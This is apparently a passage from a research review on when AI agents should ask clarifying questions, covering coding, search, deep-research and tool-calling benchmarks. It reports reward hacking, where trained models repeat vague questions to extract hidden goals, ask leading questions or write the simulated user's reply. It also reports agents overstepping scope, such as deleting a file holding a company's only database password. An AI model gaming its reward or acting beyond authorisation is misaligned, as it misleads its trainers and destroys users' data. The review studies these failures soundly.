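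| Information | Example | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The error message | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation | Which functions to change | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | The Python version | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behavior | The correct return value | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
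| External references | Linked documentation | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

An error message often identifies the file or line at fault, which may explain its high weight. But the margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative.

#### Questions that users can answer

Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the shortened issue lacked the answer and the original contained it. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see, copy or do. For example, "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" isn't. Users can share an error log or run a test but usually can't describe the order in which a program's internal components run.

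Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Success leveled off as the number grew, while the share of answerable questions fell.

#### The reward and results

CLARITI has 8 billion parameters. It first imitated 3,000 examples, then learned from a reward with four equally weighted parts:

reward = ¼ × (new + varied + answerable + relevant).

"New" is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer. The "varied" score falls when questions resemble each other or questions written for other issues. "Answerable" is the share of questions that the original issue answers, and "relevant" is the average weight of the information the questions request. The system checks these in order, and a set of questions that fails any check gets no reward.

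The final test used 250 issues, with GPT-5 playing the user.

| Source of questions | Issues resolved | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI, fully trained | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete issue, no questions | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three issues, so the two perform about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. Its success rate fell to 24.4% without the reward for answerable questions and to 32.0% without the reward for relevance.

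Even so, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable, about the same as GPT-5's. A real user would face about two unanswerable questions per issue. The measure may be too strict, though, since a user could run a command and report something that wasn't in the original issue.

### How models game the rewards

A model trained with reinforcement learning can learn shortcuts that score well. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* reports one from early experiments, which used an overly cooperative simulated user. When the model asked "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the simulated user revealed the next part of its goal, so the model learned to repeat such questions. Later training used a stricter simulator, which answered vague questions with replies like "No, that's all."

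Li and colleagues restrict their simulated user further. It isn't given the correct answer, must not mention figures, and supplies only the one detail the model asks for. But its replies still have to be accurate. When a 3-billion-parameter model played the user, the trained model asked for clarification on only 46.2% of ambiguous questions. In a check of eight conversations, that simulated user had contradicted its own intent in seven, so good questions often went unrewarded.

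A model might also earn credit by asking leading questions. For example, it might guess that a customer wants to pay by gift card and ask, "Shall I use your gift card?" The information-gain method compares the goal's probability before the question with its probability after the reply, so mentioning the gift card could earn credit whatever the customer says. CIGAsk includes the question in both versions of the conversation, so only the reply can earn credit. In CLEAT, a fixed program component sets the wording of the questions that the method tests, but the agent can still write other questions itself.

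Some CIGAsk models wrote both the question and the user's reply. Li and colleagues subtract 0.3 for malformed questions. They also found that a model learned poorly when it scored its own questions. When they replaced the frozen copy that scored the questions with the model in training, the answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The methods discourage constant asking to different degrees. With 16% of requests ambiguous, CIGAsk's timing reward averages −0.20 for always asking, −0.05 for never asking and +0.05 for asking only when the request is ambiguous. The information-gain reward may weaken this deterrent, because a reply can make the correct answer more likely even when the request was clear. That could explain why adding it raised the ask rate on clear requests from 16.7% to 26.0%. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for each question only if the benchmark specifies one. Otherwise,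 a needless question lowers the agent's reward only if it leads to a worse result.

Each of CLARITI's four checks blocks a different way to earn reward with poor questions. Without the first, Vijayvargiya and colleagues report, the model would read that a build failed with exit code 1 and then ask for the exit code, a question that is easy to answer but useless. The check for variety stops the model from asking every user for their software version, and the other two discourage questions about hidden internals and unimportant details. The reward uses shares and averages, so asking more questions of the same quality doesn't raise it. For one issue on which GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

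### Whether the skill carries over

The information-gain model was trained only on shopping conversations, yet it helped more with airline tasks. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, average success rose by 5.4 points on airline tasks and 1.4 points on shopping tasks. But there were only 50 airline tasks, so 5.4 points is fewer than three tasks per agent. When Huang and colleagues applied the same reward to Qwen3-4B, success on a newer version of the benchmark rose from 23.8% to 25.0% for airline tasks and fell from 20.9% to 18.0% for shopping tasks.

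CLEAT was trained on travel planning and a puzzle game, then tested on two other games without further training. In one, where the agent has to draw out a user's intentions, its score rose from 185.5 to 209.2, compared with 200.0 for the best alternative. In the other, a version of 20 Questions, its score rose from 49.1% to 57.7%. The best alternative scored 54.9%, and the difference between the two is about as large as the variation between runs.

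Li and colleagues show that CIGAsk works on three datasets, but they retrained the model for each one. They also gave two unfamiliar sets of general questions to the model trained on financial tables, which asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other. When it had to answer directly, it was as accurate as the original model, so the training did no obvious harm. This test doesn't show whether the model asked for clarification on the right questions.

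CLARITI's training and test issues came from different code repositories, so it can handle unfamiliar software projects. But its weights are specific to software, and a developer would have to repeat the analysis for travel booking or office work. For some tasks, training may not be worth the effort. For example, REVOIR, without any training of its own, satisfied more of its users' cooking preferences than a trained model did.

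## Coding agents

Software projects usually have tests that show whether a change works, so researchers can measure whether an agent's questions lead to better code. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the group behind CLARITI, measured this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects.

### Removing detail from real issues

GPT-4o summarized each issue so vaguely that a coding agent should understand the general problem but not be able to solve it. One summary mentions "a method" that fails on a certain kind of input, without naming the method. On average, about 18% of the words in an issue also appear in its summary. Real issues that annotators marked as underspecified tend to contain more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the bug than these summaries do, so the summaries represent an unusually vague user.

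The agents worked in OpenHands, an open-source harness. They received either the full issue with developers' comments, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and knew the full issue, the comments and which files needed changing. It answered anything else with "I don't have that information". Agents with a user were told in their prompt that the user had hidden details and that they must ask for them. The resolve rates therefore measure how much the answers help, not how often agents would choose to ask.

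All six models resolved more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, and they resolved the most when they had the full issue. The largest relative gain from asking was 74%. The table gives approximate rates for five models, most of them calculated from other figures in the paper. The minimums were calculated using 74% as the upper limit on each model's gain.

| Model | Summary only | Summary with questions | Full issue |
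|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | At least 35% | 62% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | At least 22% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | At least 15% | 27% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 5% to 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% to 4% | 5% | 9% |

The sixth model, Qwen 3 Coder, resolved about 55% with questions. The figures for Qwen and Sonnet 4 are the least certain because the paper elsewhere gives their rates with questions as 46% and 41.8%. These models date from 2024 to mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

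#### Using the answers

Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 learned about the same amount from their questions, as measured by how far the answers changed the meaning of the task description, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku 26.8%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues take this as a sign that using information matters as much as getting it. They may be right, but each model reached up to about 80% of the rate it achieved when given the full issue, so most of the difference between them is probably due to ordinary coding ability.

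Qwen 3 Coder is a clearer case of a model that didn't make good use of the answers it got. It asked an average of six questions per issue and got about as much information as Sonnet 4 did with four. When the user told it which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It resolved 52% of the issues for which it had got the file names and 55% of the others.

Asking questions didn't reduce the agents' work either. Sonnet 4 took about 65 steps per issue with the summary alone and 75 when it could ask.

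#### Noticing the gap

In a separate test, agents received either the full issue or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. The neutral prompt told them to ask if anything was unclear, while the strongest said their success depended on having all the details. The table uses the two error rates defined earlier for detectors.

| Model | Missed gaps, neutral | Needless questions, neutral | Missed gaps, strong | Needless questions, strong |
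|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With stronger encouragement to ask questions, Sonnet 4 became more accurate, Llama asked about nearly everything, and DeepSeek unexpectedly almost stopped asking. Qwen never asked under any prompt. Sonnet 3.5 did best with a medium-strength prompt, with rates of 9% for missed gaps and 24% for needless questions.

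These results are worse than they look because the test was easy. A summary is short and vague, while a full issue often contains code and error messages, so a program that only counted words might have done well. However, the researchers counted only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that read the code before asking could have been marked as failing to ask.

### A separate agent to look for gaps

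An agent writing code may not check what the request left out. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore split the work between one agent that looks for missing information and another that writes the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, this system resolved 69.4% of issues in an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent.

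Edwards and Schuster report that this let the system match agents that had the complete issues. They also found that it asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, as a good detector should. However, a system with several agents may also use more computation per issue, so the comparison with a single agent doesn't by itself show that the separation caused the improvement.

*Ask or Assume?* was revised in June 2026, according to the blog post *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026). The revised abstract extends the claim to open-weight models and keeps the 69.4% figure but omits the 61.2% figure. The comparison with Sonnet 4.5 comes from the March version.

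The method did less well in a test reported in *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method. CONTRA's agent first collects many possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves, which is similar to choosing questions by their value of information. The test used the programming tasks in ClarifyCodeBench and allowed each method up to five questions, with agents built on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

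With all four models, *CONTRA* had a higher F1 score than Edwards and Schuster's method, ClarifyGPT or a simple prompt to ask. Like HiL-Bench's Ask-F1, this score combines precision and recall. *CONTRA* also found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model. Its inventors criticize Edwards and Schuster's method for leaving the decision to the model, which they say often makes it miss necessary questions. That seems plausible, since a separate detector is still a language model and may overlook the same gaps as the one writing the code.

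### When the model remembers the issue

The issues in SWE-bench Verified and the code that fixed them are public on GitHub. A model trained on an issue may have memorized the details that the researchers removed. Vijayvargiya and colleagues mention this leakage as one possible reason some models did well with only the summary.

One example is a vague issue about how a program should interpret two-digit years in web dates. Qwen 3 Coder recited the relevant internet standards from memory, concluded that the program's cutoff of 70 was wrong, and wrote a correct fix. The fix may have come from training data on the standards rather than on the issue itself, but the benchmark can't distinguish the two.

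A calculation with invented numbers shows how memory would distort the results. Suppose a model can resolve 30% of vague issues without asking and 60% with answers, a gain of 30 points. If it also remembers the fixes for a fifth of the issues and always resolves those, its scores become

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44% without asking, and

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68% with answers.

The gain falls to 24 points. Remembering the fix therefore makes the model look better at guessing than it is, and makes questions look less useful. A model that remembers the fix also doesn't need to ask, so its low ask rate may not predict its behavior on a company's private code. The size of the error probably varies between models, which makes them harder to compare.

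A second weakness is that Vijayvargiya and colleagues assume the full issues lack nothing important, because human annotators had already removed the unclear ones. If the annotators missed some, the evaluation would penalize an agent for asking a sensible question about them.

### Misunderstood requests and faulty code

A failed test doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it and wrote bad code. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures using 163 recent tasks from 31 Python and Java projects, none of them from earlier benchmarks. They left each request as its author wrote it. GPT-5.4 then examined the request, the developers' discussion and the code they finally accepted, and listed important details that the request left implicit. A second model call checked the list against the evidence, and two of the researchers reviewed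 every entry.

The requests averaged about 300 words but still left an average of 4.5 such details implicit. In one request, a user complains that a program removes spaces at the edges of text when it imports tab-separated files, even when the option to do so is turned off. The user doesn't mention that comma-separated files must keep working as before. An agent that changed the import code shared by both formats would fix the reported bug but break comma-separated imports.

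Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, the agents resolved 31.5% of the tasks. In 46.7% of runs, about two thirds of all failures, the main failure was in working out the requirements or planning the change. The most common single problem was missing implicit requirements, which occurred in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs.

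The agents could not ask anyone, so this tests how well they infer what is wanted from the request and the code. It also treats the developers' eventual choice as the right one. In some cases, a careful agent would have made that choice from the evidence in the repository. In others, a different choice would have been just as reasonable, and the agent could only have settled it by asking. The 46.7% figure doesn't separate these cases, so it can't show how many of the failures a question would have prevented.

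In the tasks by Liu and colleagues, the project always contains the evidence agents need to work out the requirements. Agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of these requirements when their instructions told them to treat the user's request as evidence of what the task needed instead of as a complete specification. So part of the problem is that agents take requests too literally, and developers can reduce this by changing the instructions, without having agents ask users anything.

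### Building a whole project

An agent building new software has only the request to work from, without the existing code that a bug-fixing agent can learn from, so a missing detail may affect the whole design. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this in *ICAE-Bench*, with 480 tasks in 12 programming languages. They start from a working open-source project, write a detailed description of what it does, then remove details to produce three versions with different amounts of information. The agent starts with one of these versions and no source code.

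For example, the vaguest version might ask for a program that reads certain files, without listing all the formats or explaining what to do with damaged files. The agent can ask a simulated user a limited number of questions. Hidden tests then compare the program's output with the original project's, so the agent can organize the code differently or use another language.

Peng and colleagues used ICAE-Bench to test six models in Claude Code and OpenHands. Asking clarifying questions recovered only part of the performance the agents lost when details were missing. Agents that covered more of the hidden requirements didn't reliably pass more tests, because they had trouble keeping track of what they had learned and making it work across a whole project. Laban and Hayashi found a similar loss when users supplied details over several turns, but in ICAE-Bench the agent also has to build a large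 program around the answers.

Some of the unrecovered loss may come from the simulated user, which can reply only with prepared answers linked to certain keywords. This prevents it from inventing requirements, but a good question that lacks those keywords might get no useful reply. The original projects are also public, so models may have memorized some of them, as with SWE-bench Verified.

### Actions outside the request

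Mistakes in operating live systems are more serious than a program that fails its tests, which is usually easy to throw away. Ji and colleagues study such mistakes using maintenance tasks. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total, by combining four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two levels of how much damage a mistake could do.

An agent crossed a boundary if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Agents did this in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, depending on the model and harness. They often asked or stopped instead of acting, so the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3% in the paper's detailed results. The abstract, however, gives the higher range as the share of all runs.

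The agents hardly responded to how serious a mistake would be. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained and 64.0% when the instruction involved a shared or live system. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked a question in 42.0% of runs in the first case and 47.1% in the second. By the break-even rule, a large increase in the possible loss should have raised the rate of asking much more.

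Agents asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that a vague target gives an agent an obvious question, because it can see several candidates and ask which one the user meant. A vague action is harder to ask about. As the action became less clear, Claude Code's ask rate rose from 30.2% to 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, then fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Knowing only that an action is dangerous doesn't give an agent a particular question to ask, which may be why danger had so little effect on how often agents asked.

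#### What the user allows

A request may also leave out what the agent is allowed to touch. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a casual request to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a company's database password. A cautious agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

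Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions, which differed only in whether the prompt included a section headed "Scope of consent" stating what the agent was authorized to do. The table shows how often Claude Code went beyond the authorized actions.

| Model in Claude Code | With the consent section | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

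The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot set. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the prompts and folders, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6. An explicit statement of limits can help, but its average effect across ordinary requests may be small.

The harness made a larger difference. On the main set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. This caution doesn't seem to have reduced task completion much. Averaged over three models, agents completed 74.8% of their tasks in OpenHands and 69.9% in Claude Code, although the OpenHands figures exclude runs that timed out.

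The absolute rates are probably somewhat too high. In a check of 50 runs, a person disagreed with about a quarter of the automatic judgments that an agent had overstepped. All of these errors came from one type of scenario.

### Clarifying questions and permission prompts

The harness also affects whether agents ask what the user meant, as it did on HiL-Bench. Ji and colleagues found that the model Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness but in 10.5% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. In OpenCode, it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it, though they didn't test this. The model also matters, since Haiku 4.5 asked often in both Claude Code and OpenCode, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked.

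Coding products also have permission prompts, which ask the user to approve a command before the agent runs it. Users can usually choose between approving every action, letting the agent make low-risk changes by itself, and letting it do everything without approval. Both studies of boundary crossing turned these prompts off, so their error rates apply to fully autonomous agents, not to the same products with a person approving each step.

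A permission prompt is a poor substitute for a clarifying question because the user has to spot the mistake in a command with a list of files, just as they would have to spot it in a plan. Asking the user what they mean by "the old reports" reveals the misunderstanding directly.

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic figures cited by Ji and colleagues, and the company introduced an automatic mode partly because people were tired of approving them. At that rate, each answer provides on average only about 0.37 bits of information. If each prompt takes ten seconds, it takes the user about two and a half minutes of answering prompts for every action they reject.

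The approval rate doesn't show how many of the accepted actions were mistakes. The agents may usually have been right, or the users may have stopped reading. Either way, fewer prompts about routine commands would let users pay more attention to the ones that matter. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person involved when an agent changes systems that many others depend on. On tasks that controlled network traffic, deployment or server capacity, agents exceeded the intended scope in 59.8% to 77.2% of runs, compared with at most 37.6% in other kinds of work. Ji and colleagues also propose that the operating system block the most destructive commands until someone confirms them, which would work even if the agent didn't notice that anything was unclear.

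## Web search, research and assistant tasks

A search agent that misunderstands a question rarely destroys anything, but its mistake can be harder to spot than a bug in code. The agent returns a well-sourced answer to a different question, and the user has no test to run that would reveal the error.

### DiscoBench

*When Search Agents Should Ask* presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions from researchers at Tencent and Tsinghua University. Each question has several steps, called checkpoints, and the agent needs the answer to each one to reach the next. The researchers wrote complete questions, mostly in Chinese, then made one to three checkpoints in each question unclear. The 463 ambiguous points are of four types:

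- Entity (38%): the description fits more than one thing. For example, a question mentions a game by the studio Pathea that "won an award", and two of its games did.
- Factual error (27%): the user has a detail wrong. One question calls the Netherlands the "Land of Hajimi", an invented nickname, instead of the "Land of Windmills".
- Version (24%): the answer depends on the date. A footballer came on as a substitute twice in March and April 2018, for a different teammate each time.
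- Criteria (11%): the standard is unclear. A city "among the top three" for beer festivals could be Munich, in a world ranking, or Harbin, in a Chinese one.

At each checkpoint, the agent can search, ask the user or answer. If it asks the right question, a simulated user gives it a clue, such as the name of the award. An agent that guesses the wrong Pathea game will still find a publisher for it, so nothing later in the chain reveals the mistake.

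Without a hint about ambiguity, the best of 11 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. It asked the user an average of 0.84 clarifying questions per task, although the tasks averaged 2.2 ambiguous points. The table shows how five models did without a hint, with a prompt that warned them about ambiguity and encouraged them to ask, and on unambiguous questions.

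| Model | No hint | With hint | Unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1% | 50.2% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 53.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.5% | 38.9% | 74.4% |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1% | 15.2% | 42.9% |

The hint helped models notice ambiguity more than it helped them finish the task. Averaged over ten models, the F1 score for asking at the right checkpoints rose from 45.3% to 64.9%, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's share of correct answers fell from 39.8% to 38.9%, a difference of only two questions.

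#### Searching instead of asking

The researchers compared what nine models did at the 146 ambiguous checkpoints that all nine reached.

| What the agent did | Average success at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Guessed after three searches or fewer | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |

If a request could refer to either of two games, an agent that keeps searching will learn more about both but won't find out which one the user meant, because no web page records that. The researchers suggest that agents that keep searching have often already found several candidates but fail to ask the user which is right.

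That seems right, but the figures don't show that extra searching makes a guess worse. Agents probably search longer at harder checkpoints, and MiniMax did slightly better after more searches. It's safer to conclude that the extra searches didn't help.

The success rate for asking would probably be lower with real users, because the researchers designed every ambiguity so that a single clue would resolve it, and the simulated user always had that clue. Still, asking beat a quick guess by at least 29 points for every model.

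These differences compound over a long task. An agent that guesses at three ambiguous checkpoints, with a 56.5% chance of being right each time, gets all three right 18% of the time, compared with 81% for an agent that asks and has a 93.4% chance each time. This also helps explain why the hint improved final answers so little, since an agent that notices two of three ambiguities can still fail the task.

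Agents almost never asked before searching, and no model did so at more than seven of the 146 checkpoints. This is often sensible, because an agent may not know that two games won awards until it searches. Trinh and colleagues similarly found that most gaps in database tasks became visible only once the agent had explored the database. But the models often failed to ask even after searching. Gemini asked at 55% of the checkpoints, and Hunyuan at only 23%.

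A model that rarely asks questions may still ask good ones. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but 95% of them targeted the real ambiguity. This percentage is uncertain because it is based on only about 15 questions. MiniMax asked almost nine times as often, and 61% of its questions led to progress.

More reasoning may help search agents decide when to ask, although this finding comes from one model. Doubao detected 37% of ambiguous points at medium reasoning effort and 47% at high effort. Extra reasoning brought no such benefit in the trivia tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues. A search agent may be able to use the extra reasoning to compare the candidates it has found.

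### Deep research agents

A deep research agent writes a long report, so a misunderstanding can waste more of the user's reading time than a wrong short answer would. To learn what people leave out of research queries, Wen and colleagues had three junior researchers use an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks. Whenever a report wasn't what they wanted, they rewrote the query and tried again.

In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the original one. The researchers had most often left out the scope (45%), such as the period or population. They had also left out precise technical terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%), such as which criteria to compare.

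Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of detail from queries in three existing benchmarks and checked the results by hand. When they asked GPT-4o to distinguish such rewrites from human-written queries, it was right 58% of the time in one test and 54% in another, so the rewrites looked fairly natural.

The table shows results for queries missing all three kinds of detail. Quality measures how well the report met the original need, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three columns show how agents responded to the incomplete queries.

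| Agent and benchmark | Quality, complete query | Quality, incomplete query | Asked | Stated an assumption | Noticed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
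| GPT-5.4, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi, ResearchQA | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi, ScholarQA-Bench | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| Tongyi, DeepResearch Bench | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

Quality fell by 26% to 65%. Removing only the scope or the technical terms also clearly lowered quality in most cases, while removing only the preferences usually had little effect.

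One user asks about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When Wen and colleagues removed the operation from the query, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Vaguer wording doesn't always lower the score, though. When they replaced "sodium hydroxide" and "zeolite" with "a base" and "a mineral adsorbent" in another query, DR Tulu still discussed the right materials and its score rose.

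A user would have trouble telling from the citations that a report had answered a different question from the one they meant to ask. For the two agents that Wen and colleagues could check, cited sources supported the claims about as often with an incomplete query as with a complete one.

The agents' searches may provide a better warning. When queries were incomplete, more of the agents' search terms were ones that hadn't appeared in the user's query, earlier searches or the documents they had found. The agents were probably filling gaps with what they had learned in training. Wen and colleagues suggest using the share of such terms as a sign that a query is incomplete. This would be easy to measure, but they didn't test how well it identifies incomplete queries.

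#### Why stated assumptions went with larger losses

In three of four conditions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap, probably because the gaps an agent notices tend to be serious. This doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm.

Suppose 80 of 100 queries have a mild gap that lowers quality by 10%, and 20 have a serious one that lowers it by 50%. The agent states an assumption for 15 of the serious gaps and for 5 of the mild ones. Those 20 reports lose an average of

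(15 × 50% + 5 × 10%) / 20 = 40%,

while the other 80 lose only 12.5%. Stating the assumption had no effect on any report, yet the reports with assumptions look more than three times as bad.

In one of the study's examples, the original query asks how temperature affects the trapping nets of the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*, while the incomplete version says only "a fungus". DR Tulu said it would cover two kinds of fungal system, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. A report that covered the same two systems without saying so would have been just as far from what the user wanted.

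The comparison also pools three agents and three benchmarks. DR Tulu stated assumptions in about half of its runs on DeepResearch Bench but only an eighth of those on ResearchQA, and the benchmarks differ in how much an incomplete query lowers quality. Some of the difference between the two groups of runs may therefore come from the mix of tasks.

Finally, the experiment ended with the first report, so the scoring left out the main benefit of a stated assumption, which is that the user can correct it. To measure the effect fairly, researchers could randomly instruct an agent to state or omit its assumptions on the same queries, then let users reply and compare the final reports.

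### Missing arguments in tool calls

An assistant that uses tools can notice a gap when it tries to fill in a tool's fields, called arguments. If a user asks "How is today's weather?" and the weather tool requires a place and a date, the assistant can fill in the date but not the place. If neither the conversation nor an earlier tool result gives the place, the assistant can tell from the empty argument that it needs to ask which city the user means.

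*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns annotators who label training examples against treating a question as the safe default when a tool argument is empty. Under its rules, the assistant should answer or call the tool if it has enough information, and say that it can't help if no realistic reply from the user would solve the problem. Annotators must also check earlier tool results, which often supply the missing value.

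#### Ask-when-Needed

An early method, Ask-when-Needed, turns this check into an instruction. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) began by having ten volunteers write 1,000 instructions for 100 real tools, then sorted the faulty ones into four groups. Of these, 56% lacked key information, 17% contained an error, such as a mistyped password, 15% asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11% could refer to several things. The volunteers had the list of tools in front of them, so ordinary users probably leave out more.

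Wang and colleagues then built NoisyToolBench by introducing these faults into 200 clear instructions. Before each tool call, Ask-when-Needed has the model compare the request with the tool's description and ask the user about anything missing or wrong. The table shows GPT-4o's results without and with Ask-when-Needed.

| Fault in the instruction | Responded correctly to the fault | Made the right tool calls | Completed the task |
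|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Several possible meanings | 18% → 80% | 28% → 46% | 16% → 30% |
| Error | 12% → 60% | 12% → 44% | 10% → 32% |
| Beyond the tools | 10% → 92% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Without the extra step, GPT-4o asked about missing information half the time but rarely questioned an instruction that looked complete. The step helped most with these seemingly complete instructions. When information was missing, it led to many more good questions but hardly any more completed tasks, so GPT-4o must often have failed even after getting the answer.

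The reasoning model o3-mini never asked the right question without the extra step. With that step, it asked about missing information in 78% of cases and completed 52% of those tasks instead of 16%.

The step did little harm on 200 clear instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 54% to 51%, and three other models did as well as before or slightly better. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many needless questions the models asked about those instructions. These models are now old, and NoisyToolBench is mainly useful as a record of how much a simple prompt could change their results.

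#### Choosing which argument to ask about

When several tool arguments are uncertain, the assistant has to choose which question to ask. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) assigns probabilities to the possible tools and their possible argument values. It scores each question by the expected value of perfect information, the measure described earlier, minus a penalty that discourages redundant questions.

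An example with invented numbers shows why it helps to consider tools and arguments together. A user says "Send Sam the report." The assistant is 90% sure that the user wants email rather than chat, but the user has two contacts named Sam, who are equally likely to be the recipient. Its best guess at both the tool and the recipient has a 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% chance of being right.

| Question | Chance of the right call afterwards | Gain |
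|---|---|---|
| Which Sam? | 90% | 45 points |
| Email or chat? | 50% | 5 points |

The assistant should therefore ask which Sam the user means. A check for empty arguments might miss this, because "Sam" looks like a value. After the user answers, another question about the recipient would mostly repeat the last one, so the added penalty makes the assistant less likely to ask it. Asking about email or chat would now gain 10 points, which may or may not be worth the interruption.

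The method also separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the model's own predictions, which a simple confidence score mixes together. Suri and colleagues report 7% to 39% better coverage of ambiguous tasks than prompting and other uncertainty-based methods, with about 37% to 67% as many questions.

This approach suits requests where the possible values form a short list. It's harder to apply when the argument is the text of an email, because the assistant can't list every message the user might want.

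### Preferences that emerge gradually

People planning a trip often can't list everything they want at the start, and may hint at a preference without stating it. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 471 travel-planning tasks with a simulated user who behaves this way. For example, a user who wants a direct flight might say that they keep a tight schedule and like to minimize time in transit. The user gives these hints when the agent asks about the right topic, or after several turns without progress.

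For each part of the trip, such as the flight or the hotel, the agent searches a list of options and recommends one. The best option scores 1, any other option that meets all the preferences scores 0.8, and the rest score 0. The table shows the three highest-scoring models.

| Model | Average score | Acceptable choices | Preferences revealed by the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 36% | 24% |
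| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 33% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 32% | 26% |

These results are poor. Each list contained ten options that broke a preference, up to four acceptable ones, and some that didn't match the search. An agent that excluded the mismatches and chose at random would be right up to 29% of the time. However, Qian and colleagues had also made the task harder by deliberately corrupting the search results.

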